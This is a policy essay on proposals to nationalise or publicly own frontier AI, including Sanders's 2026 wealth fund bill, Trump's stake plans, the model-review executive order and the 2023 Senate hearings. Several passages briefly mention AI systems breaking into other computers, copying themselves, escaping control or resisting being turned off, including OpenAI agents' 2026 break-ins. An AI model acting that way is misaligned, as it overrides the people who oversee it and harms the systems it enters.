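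In 2024 Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University proposed a much milder measure, public AI, meaning computing centres and models that the government builds and runs with its own staff. Private companies would carry on beside it, as private couriers do beside the postal service. It would do little to prevent extinction, since it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and it would not by itself compensate people who lose their jobs. But public agencies would depend less on a few suppliers, and the government would employ people who have trained large models, whom it would need if it were to inspect, license or own frontier models.

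### Half the shares

Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments owned by the state. Sanders had made the case earlier that month in a *New York Times* essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He argued that AI companies had built their models from books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth, as Norwegians and Alaskans do with oil. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves proposed public funds with stakes in AI.

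The comparison with oil supports a public claim, but it doesn't establish how large the public's share should be. It also doesn't explain why the money should go only to Americans, since people around the world wrote the training data. Writers whose books the companies copied would receive no more than people who have never published anything.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would therefore cover chipmakers, cloud companies and robot manufacturers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A chatbot company that uses only small models would not be taxed unless it also ran a large data centre.

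Each company would pay in new shares. For example, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half. The company would pay no cash, but each existing shareholder's percentage stake would halve. The Treasury would receive the same mix of share classes as existing shareholders, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes.

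Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would owe the fund more shares whenever it issued new ones, including to employees. This would make it expensive to raise money by selling shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the tax, half of it owned by the fund, and sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. It must give the fund an equal number of shares for free. If the company is then worth $110 billion, the fund has $55 billion and the new investors have $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $45 billion instead of $50 billion. Those shareholders would gain only if the data centre added more than $20 billion to the company's value. Many companies would therefore borrow instead or build less.

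An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to one party. The commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors for each company's board. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

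With exactly half the votes, the commission could usually block a decision but could not pass one alone. Sanders told Roll Call (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*) that board members could work to stop decisions that might cause widespread job losses. That would be difficult, because most of the jobs at risk are at the AI companies' customers. If a bank wanted to replace its clerks, an AI company's directors could prevent it only by refusing to sell the bank the software.

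Sanders also said that the public must be able to slow AI down. Yet the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This is a sensible rule against a government-run cartel, but it could prevent the commission from making all the leading laboratories pause together. The commission could hold back a single company, but would then face the familiar objection that the company's competitors would overtake it.

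The break-up rule is the most drastic part of the bill. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days of the bill's passage, so that the public's half stake covered only the AI business. Google, for instance, would have to separate its AI work from its search engine, which already depends on it. By comparison, the telephone company AT&T had two years to carry out the break-up it agreed to in 1982. The bill also bars any entity engaged in another business from holding an AI company. Read literally, that might force out ordinary investors such as insurance companies.

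### The $1,000 dividend

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and there are about 342 million people in the country, so each would get

$350 billion ÷ 342 million ≈ $1,023

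a year, before the costs of running the fund. That is almost the same as the $1,000 that Alaska's oil fund paid each resident in 2025.

Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* gives the $7 trillion figure without a list of companies, so readers cannot check it. The figure is half of $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth less than $2 trillion, so most of the money must come from companies that make chips, run data centres or build robots.

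The more serious problem is where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares. Sanders expected the money to come from dividends, according to Roll Call, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Shareholders receive dividends in proportion to their holdings, so for the fund to receive $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, or 5% of their value. Large American companies typically pay between 1% and 2%. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 a person.

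The commission's directors could press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on research and data centres. Some people would welcome that as a way to slow AI down. Lower spending would also make the companies less likely to grow enough to pay for the health care, education and housing that the bill promises later. The bill only authorises Congress to spend the money, so nobody would receive a cheque until Congress passed another law.

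### Who would lose if the shares fell?

Sanders's office also claimed that if AI companies lost value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is mostly wrong, because a company's losses fall on its shareholders and the public would own half the shares. If the companies' combined value fell from $14 trillion to $7 trillion, the fund would fall from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, and a 5% payout would fall from $1,023 a person to about $512.

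The claim is right in a narrower sense. The government would pay nothing for the shares, so it would have no investment to lose, and shareholders are not liable for a bankrupt company's debts. The bill also bans using the fund to rescue failing companies. But Congress could still rescue them with other money, and would have more reason to if millions of voters relied on the payments. Some Americans would also lose at the start, because the pension funds that Sanders mentions already own shares in many companies, and the tax would halve their stake in any AI company among them.

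A fund that owns only AI companies is riskier than Norway's, which invested its oil money in thousands of companies around the world. The concentration could be useful, however, because AI shares would probably be worth most if AI replaced many workers, which is when people would most need the money. In that sense, the fund would insure people against a wave of job losses that has not yet come. It would pay little if AI did less than expected, but then fewer people would have lost their jobs to it.

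The public could share the profits without the state holding votes in the companies. In an essay that June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that taxes on relevant companies, or a higher tax on capital gains, could pay for a universal basic income if job losses became large and permanent. These taxes would avoid the break-up rule and the fight over company boards, but a future Congress could repeal them more easily than it could hand back half of an industry.

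### Trump's "partnership"

President Trump supported the idea of a public stake at almost the same time as Sanders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that on 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and talked of giving "pieces" to the American public as a partner in the industry. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reported that he was still promoting the idea on 22 June.

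The Trump administration had set a precedent in 2025, when it demanded 10% of the chipmaker Intel as it replaced a grant made under President Biden. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that the administration went on to announce deals with more than two dozen companies. Those deals involved bargaining over grants, contracts and permits, whereas Sanders would take the shares by law. Trump also said little about using shareholder votes to change what the companies do, which is half the purpose of Sanders's bill.

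In early July, the *Financial Times* reported that Sam Altman had suggested leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to an American public fund (relayed in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). If OpenAI is worth $850 billion, its 5% would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $124 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each person would get about $6 a year. This would be a cheap way for OpenAI to win public support and perhaps to head off Sanders.

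A month after Trump first promised to meet the companies "in the very near future", the meeting was still only planned, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). Stan noted that no legal mechanism existed for such stakes. Sanders's bill also has little chance while Republicans control Congress. Like the superintelligence bill, it will lapse in January unless it passes first.

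### Control without ownership

Under soft nationalisation, the government controls private AI companies through contracts, reviews and security rules. Hammond thought this was much more likely than the government buying the companies, and it began to happen in 2026.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that he had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but delayed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other people in the industry. The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary review:

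1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on will be covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
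5. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order does not let the government refuse permission, and it explicitly rules out using the review to create compulsory licensing. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the order could not have imposed licensing anyway, because that would need authority from Congress. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that the order created a government test for whether a model is dangerous, which a licensing system would need.

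Within weeks the government was doing more than the order described. It first banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a move that the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, called chaotic. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company limited access under pressure from the administration. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer for the Foundation for American Innovation, concluded that the voluntary review was really an involuntary licensing system.

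*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that is also its customer and regulator. It says the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had already made this clear. According to the paper, the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" when the company refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands, although officials could simply have cancelled the contract and found another supplier.

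The rules for the review remain unclear. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but not open models. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The exemption is odd for a security policy, since nobody can recall an open model after its release.

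CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

The main proposals differ in who would control frontier models and who would profit from them.

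| Proposal | What the state would own | Who would control frontier models | Who would get the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | Whole companies | The state | The state |
| Jennings, 2023 | The most advanced models | A Humane AI Commission | Not specified |
| Hogarth's Island, 2023 | A laboratory shared by governments | The governments together | Companies, once a system is proved safe |
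| Public option, 2024 | Its own computers and models | Each owner, public or private | Private companies keep theirs |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | Half the shares | Companies, with a public veto | Half to the public |
| Altman's suggestion, 2026 | 5% of the shares | Companies | 5% to the public |
| Review order, 2026 | Nothing | Companies, under government pressure | Private shareholders |

### The case against state control

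Opponents mainly fear that the state would slow innovation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that competition shows which ideas work, whereas officials would pick winners and protect them. He cited Alfred Kahn, an economist who in the 1970s ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. Kahn found that an agency responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of existing companies. The board had become so protective of the airlines that he helped to abolish it.

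Supporters of public ownership can answer that AI already depends heavily on the state. Jennings pointed to seven decades of taxpayer-funded research, and frontier AI is now so expensive that few newcomers could compete anyway. The historical examples are mixed. Erwin blames the Pentagon for delaying the internet by up to 17 years, from 1966 to 1983, by restricting access to its ARPANET network. But the Pentagon also funded much of the research that made the internet possible, which might have come later without that money. Erwin's better example is from 1903, when the Wright brothers flew on a budget of about $2,000 after a much more expensive government project had crashed into the Potomac.

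The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, warned that government directors would slow the arrival of new products. Sanders would reply that the public needs the power to refuse some of them. Slower innovation may be the reason people who fear extinction want public ownership, but it is a serious drawback for people who want a large dividend. Sanders's bill tries to satisfy both groups.

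The risk of political control is a more worrying objection. Thierer mentions that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop it from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A president with the same power over an AI company could demand that its chatbot treat critics of the government less favourably, or could ask for users' private conversations. Huddleston and DeHaven also worry that a regulator will go easy on a company if enforcing the rules would lower the value of the government's shares.

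Sanders's bill contains some protection against this. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own AI shares, could not have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, and could not join one for five years after leaving. They would have to publish every vote. The bill does not require them to protect free speech or keep users' data from the government, and it should. The dividend also creates a conflict that no ethics rule can remove, because voters who expect $1,000 a year from AI companies have a reason to oppose any safety rule that would reduce the payment.

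The legal objection alone may be enough to stop the bill. The law professor Ilya Somin, whom Huddleston and DeHaven quote, regards the bill as an "obvious case of confiscation" that would violate the Fifth Amendment, whatever Congress called it. A tax that takes half of a company's shares and half the votes goes well beyond raising revenue, though supporters would say that Congress has broad power to tax and may choose the form of payment. The companies would certainly sue.

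Wilkins and Tucker, who favour public stakes, argue that the critics overlook democracy, because a few companies are changing how people work and communicate while the public has little say. They add that governments own all or part of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel, and that the US government's stake in Intel was worth five times what it paid. One successful investment doesn't prove much, and a carmaker, unlike an AI company, cannot influence what millions of people read. But Wilkins and Tucker also criticise the Trump administration for making its deals with almost no public debate, and that complaint applies equally to the model reviews. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". Rejecting public ownership would not keep politics out of AI, because the government can already restrict who uses a model without owning a share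 or publishing a rule.

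## What Congress did in 2023, and which warnings it took up

In 2023 senators questioned experts at length about job losses and extinction. They discussed the proposed pause for a few minutes before dismissing it, and did not discuss nationalisation at either of the Senate's two best-known AI hearings. The strongest measure they considered was licensing, which Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed in May and two senators adopted in September, but it did not become law.

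### Three ways to regulate AI

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman, the psychologist Gary Marcus, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), thirteen senators spoke, including four from outside the subcommittee. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of software imitating his voice to read remarks written by ChatGPT. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

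John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models would need a licence. Altman said a limit on training compute would be easiest to write, though the agency would have to adjust it as training methods improved. He preferred a limit based on ability, and suggested covering models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Such a limit would match the danger more closely, but it would be hard to use in licensing training, for the same reason that "more powerful than GPT-4"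 was hard to apply in the pause letter.

Altman also said that the licence was not meant for "what these models are capable of today". He was asking Congress to regulate systems OpenAI hoped to build, and its existing product might not have needed a licence.

Marcus wanted AI systems reviewed much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews new medicines. Before offering a system to roughly 100 million people, a developer would have to convince outside scientists that its benefits outweighed its harms. An agency would monitor the system after release and could order a recall. He also asked for more public money for safety research.

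Montgomery proposed "precision regulation", which would regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, including tests for bias, and companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine.

If a bank used a small language model to decide who gets a loan, Montgomery's rules would apply because a biased decision can do serious harm, but Altman's probably would not because the model is small. A much more powerful model that writes jokes for a few thousand subscribers would need a licence under Altman's proposal, but Montgomery's rules would hardly affect it. Marcus's review would apply to either model only if its developer wanted to release it on a huge scale.

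Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, identified the weakness in regulating by use, which is that the same model that writes a joke can also write material for election fraud. Montgomery's best argument was that existing agencies could act sooner, because they already had authority over areas such as lending and hiring, while Congress would still have to design a new agency. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was not persuaded. He said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and that he could not understand how IBM could think such a transformative technology needed no agency. Montgomery later conceded to Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine a need for such an agency.

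The senators also had doubts about agencies. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, warned that companies would easily outmanoeuvre regulators who lacked money and scientific expertise. Marcus feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates and its rules keep out smaller competitors. Altman wanted to exempt small companies and open-source developers from the heaviest rules, which partly answers this objection. But the few companies that needed licences would still have had a strong incentive to influence the standards.

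Hawley thought agencies usually end up captured by the industries they regulate, and preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade and that nobody knew how existing law applied to AI. A right to sue could make a company more careful about false medical advice, but it is a poor remedy for human extinction because no one would be left to sue.

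### A threat to humanity, or to jobs?

Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers. When he questioned Altman, he quoted Altman's 2015 blog post, which said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to "the continued existence of humanity". He then said Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

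This misread the post, which was about machines wiping people out, but Altman did not correct it. He replied that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs", that it would automate some jobs entirely, and that better ones would replace them. He thought government would have to do most of the work of limiting the harm from job losses. Montgomery also expected new jobs, gave her own job as an example, and mentioned IBM's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030.

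Marcus was less reassuring about work. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would replace a large fraction of jobs in the long run, whereas earlier technologies had always created new occupations. He guessed AGI might be 50 years away. He then pointed out that Altman had avoided the question: "Sam's worst fear I do not think is employment."

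When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He still did not mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement warning of it.

The exchange shows how easily people confused the claims, even when the person who had made the remark was in the room. A senator who thinks the danger is unemployment will propose retraining programmes, which do nothing about a machine that people cannot control. Altman had little reason to insist on the difference in front of people who might regulate his company.

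Hawley made a different mistake about jobs. He put job loss first on a list of AI's harms and said it "isn't speculative", because IBM was potentially laying off 7,800 people. The number came from a five-year forecast by IBM's chief executive, and IBM had not announced any such layoffs.

### Why senators dismissed a pause

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked whether the signatories of the pause letter had been right to call for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying that the letter covered only systems such as GPT-5 and encouraged research on making AI trustworthy. Marcus said he had supported it "spiritually, not literally". He would have paused releases to very large numbers of people until outsiders had reviewed them, but saw no need to stop training GPT-5.

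Altman thought "the frame of the letter is wrong". (In Hendrix's transcript, his answer appears as part of Hawley's question.) He wanted companies to meet safety standards before training a model, instead of waiting for a date, and asked what they were supposed to do when the six months ended. This was a fair criticism of a letter that left the end of the pause unclear. But somebody has to write and enforce those standards, and in May 2023 nobody had that job. Altman also expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to stop, which is roughly what happened after its agents' break-ins in 2026.

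Hawley pressed Montgomery on whether a pause would give people time to write safety rules. She was not sure how practical a pause would be. Blumenthal then ended the discussion, saying that "the world won't wait", that America's adversaries were moving ahead and that a "flat stop sign" would worry him very much. Booker agreed: "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." He said there was no body that could enforce a pause. Marcus did not think a pause was realistic either, and said he had signed the letter calling for one to draw attention to the problem.

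Both senators were predicting that a pause would not happen, not arguing that it would be a bad idea. Booker's point about enforcement is odd coming from a member of Congress, because Congress could have created the missing enforcement body. He and his colleagues had spent much of the morning discussing an agency that could withdraw a company's licence, and such an agency could stop a training run. They were much more open to giving an agency the power to halt AI development than to halting it themselves. Blumenthal's worry about adversaries also applies to licensing, though less strongly, because a licensed company can keep working.

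### The hearing of 25 July

Blumenthal's subcommittee held its next hearing, on principles for regulation, on 25 July. The witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom had signed the extinction statement in May. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, counted the hearing as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. Only five senators attended, on a day when many others were travelling back to Washington.

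Extinction was much more prominent than it had been in May. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal said that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control held people's attention. He described an AI "programmed to resist any turning off". He also distinguished the two fears he had confused in May, saying "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs".

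Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. Making one requires some knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, which has helped keep people safe. A six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts found that AI could supply some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that it might supply all of them within two to three years. He asked Congress to protect the supply of advanced chips, require safety tests before release, and fund research on the tests, because without good measurements any approval would be "a rubber stamp".

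Bengio wanted licences for developers, as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable, and research on defences against AI that escapes control. He said good regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely, but he didn't explain the calculation. He also wanted the government to stop companies from publishing more large trained models, since anyone can cheaply adapt one to spread propaganda.

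Russell supported licensing and a national agency, and proposed two further rules that look well chosen after the break-ins of 2026. Developers would have to build in a kill switch and use it if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. A system that broke the rules would come off the market until its developer could show that it would never break them again. In 2026 OpenAI decided for itself what to pause and for how long, but Russell's rules would have legally required it to shut its agents down.

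Russell also saw the recall rule as a way to make companies spend their own money on understanding how their products worked, since they could otherwise lose those products. He had seen estimates that about $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build AGI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no public agency could match them.

Blumenthal made the witnesses sound more certain than they were. He said they all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei had given two to three years for the biological danger and expected fully autonomous systems to take longer. Bengio immediately replied that it could be a few years or a couple of decades. The difference mattered because Congress might have chosen emergency measures over a permanent agency if it had planned for the shortest forecast.

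Nobody at the hearing argued strongly for a pause. Bengio and Russell had signed the letter, but in their opening statements they asked for licences, research and recalls. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. On the same day, Anthony Aguirre said in a statement from the Future of Life Institute (2023) that the federal government "should have the capability to implement such a pause". This was a more modest request than the letter's, and close to what a licensing agency could have done.

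Hawley's concern about work differed from Blumenthal's. He described Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and asked why American workers should not have the industry's jobs at decent pay. His complaint was about who builds AI and on what terms, so it would apply even if AI displaced no workers.

### Schumer's framework

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had presented his own plan on 21 June, in a speech that his office released as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability (the ability to find out why a system gave a particular answer). Schumer called innovation the plan's "north star" and argued that safety mattered partly because people who did not trust AI would slow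 its development.

Schumer treated jobs as a security issue. He said generative AI was "already disrupting" how tens of millions of people made a living and could further erode the middle class. "Already" was premature in June 2023, when the only national count of AI layoffs stood at 3,900. His comparison with globalisation was stronger. Trade had probably made the country richer overall while hollowing out some towns, and Congress had been far too slow to help the people who lost their jobs.

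Schumer also mentioned "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether", but he rejected the idea of stopping. He said some people feared AI so much that they wanted to turn back, and "it's not that simple or that easy", because the revolution would happen with or without the United States.

The framework contained questions and aims but no draft legislation. To find answers, Schumer planned a series of AI Insight Forums. He thought ordinary hearings, where each senator asks questions for five minutes, were too slow for a subject on which Congress had little experience. He ran the forums with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

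### The nine closed forums

In *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Miller (2023) reconstructed the forums from guest lists, written statements and interviews. More than 65 senators came to the first, on 13 September, where the 22 guests included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The senators were not allowed to ask questions, and critics objected to keeping the press out. When Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand. This showed only limited consensus, since a company can support a role for government and still oppose every specific rule.

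Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended the second forum, on innovation, along with the investor Marc Andreessen, who had just published a manifesto against slowing AI down. Fortune (2023) lists the subjects of later forums, which included health care, elections, copyright and national security.

The third forum, on 1 November, dealt with the workforce. According to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*, the forum was meant to give senators a general understanding of the subject. The 15 guests included leaders from five unions and the economists Anton Korinek and Daron Acemoglu.

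The unions mostly wanted a say in how employers use AI. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United said hospitals were already using software to replace nurses' judgement. She wanted employers to have to prove that such tools were safe, and nurses to have a legal right to bargain over them. Claude Cummings Jr. of the Communications Workers of America asked for limits on surveillance and a right to appeal an AI's decision to a human. These proposals would help people who keep their jobs more than people who lose them.

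TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, used Goldman Sachs's research to argue the opposite. Miller reports that TechNet said AI would complement 63% of American jobs and leave 30% unaffected. The bank's economists assumed that AI would replace the remaining 7%, and all three figures depended on a threshold they chose as an illustration.

Later that month, Young said there had been less disagreement than he expected about protecting workers, although he still thought labour issues would divide the parties most.

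### Thirty seconds on the end of the world

The eighth forum, on the morning of 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". In his opening statement (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023), Schumer began by recalling the pause letter. He said it expressed a fear that people did not understand the risks of advanced AI, and asked whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of AGI.

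Schumer then gave each of the 17 guests up to 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they put on AGI ending in disaster or going well. Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a double-digit chance of doom. He had submitted *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), which argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Omaar, the policy analyst who had compared fear of AI to fear of a particle accelerator, declined to give a number and said the risk was about the same as that of other hypothetical dangers.

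Russell disliked the question. He told Miller that a probability suits the weather, but people can decide what happens with AI. He also said that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. His account is one participant's memory of a private meeting, and Miller does not list everyone's answers. Some of those who gave high numbers also worked for organisations that exist to study the danger. Russell added that none of the people who said there was no risk claimed to know how to control such a system, and this point does not depend on anybody's motives.

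Okezue Bell, president of the organisation Fidutam, told Miller that many comments were about how dealing with near-term problems would help prevent long-term ones. Bell gave discrimination and disinformation as examples of near-term problems. Several people told Miller that those in the room quickly rejected the idea that companies were raising the alarm only to keep competitors out. The group was not neutral on this question, since it included people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

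In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer listed the points he thought everyone agreed on, including guardrails to prevent a race to the bottom and federal support for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. The list did not include a pause. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported his impression that the panel had been calmer than much of the public debate.

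Only two senators apart from the four hosts attended any of the doomsday forum, by Miller's count. Five came to the last forum, on national security, held the same day. Schumer had asked how to prevent a race a few hours earlier, but at this forum he asked how to win one. He mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in about 450 words, and his *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023) called for more money to develop and buy military AI.

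### Frameworks and bills

In September Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law. It called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as face recognition. This went further than Altman's proposal, which was not meant for models of GPT-4's ability, and it borrowed Montgomery's idea that some uses need stricter rules. The framework also included the right to sue that Hawley had proposed, export controls aimed at China and protections for children. On jobs, the new body would only monitor and report on AI's effects. The framework never became law.

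The two senators had already introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June. Section 230 is a 1996 provision that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The bill would have made clear that a company could not use it as a defence when its own AI produced harmful content. Altman had told Graham in May that OpenAI was not claiming this protection. Hawley tried to pass the bill in December by a procedure that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it.

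In the House, Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo, both California Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, introduced a bill in June to create a purely advisory national commission on AI. Its 20 members, half chosen by each party, would have studied how the government should regulate AI and written three reports over about two years. In May, Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had told the Judiciary subcommittee that he wanted a permanent "commission" to regulate AI, like the one that oversees Wall Street.

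A Senate labour subcommittee also held a hearing on AI and the future of work on 31 October, the day before the workforce forum. A House bill, the Jobs of the Future Act, would have required a federal report on AI's effects on workers. Like the proposed commission, the bill would have produced information and left any help for workers to a later Congress.

Schumer and his three colleagues had introduced a bill of their own in October, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act. It would have paid people to find flaws in AI systems and ordered reports on data sharing, finance and military uses. The bill was very cautious, given that Schumer had called AI a revolution that would change humanity. The forums also led to a policy roadmap with no legal force. The four senators, calling themselves the Senate AI Working Group, published it in May 2024 after hearing from more than 150 experts. None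 of the 2023 bills described here became law on its own, and all of them lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Elections, children, copyright and China

Congress also spent time on worries other than the four claims, and some of them led to more specific bills. The main one was the 2024 election. In May Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling place. It wrote one that directed voters to an address it had made up. In July Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified largely about much greater dangers, but Blumenthal's first question to them was about elections, and he said there was "nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress".

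Klobuchar introduced one bill to require a notice on political advertisements with AI-generated images or video, and another to ban deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates in such advertisements. A law about fake videos is much easier to write than one about a machine that escapes control, because lawmakers can describe exactly what they want to prevent.

The senators' publicity suggests what they thought voters would care about. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, featured election integrity and the right to sue but did not mention his questions about a pause. After the July hearing, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, put election security first. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Hawley's office,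 emphasised large technology companies, supply chains and jobs moving abroad.

Senators discussed children mostly in connection with social media. Ossoff told Altman the senators would look very harshly on technology that harmed children, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, compared AI with social media, which had hurt children in ways nobody intended. She also spoke for Nashville's musicians. After asking ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks, she tried to get Altman to promise not to train models on artists' work without their consent. He said artists should have control and should benefit, but did not promise this. In October she and three other senators published a draft of the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice and likeness.

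Senators cited China as a reason not to slow AI development. Russell, who had visited Chinese laboratories a month before he testified, thought people slightly overstated the threat. Most of the systems he had seen were inferior copies of American ones, so the objection that China would overtake the United States was weaker in 2023 than it is now. Hawley worried more about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

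### Nationalisation, and what each claim produced

No senator proposed state ownership of AI companies at either Judiciary hearing, and Miller does not mention it in describing the later forums. A member of Congress may have raised the idea in passing elsewhere, but it was not on the agenda. Charles Jennings's essay in favour of nationalising AI came out in August, after both hearings.

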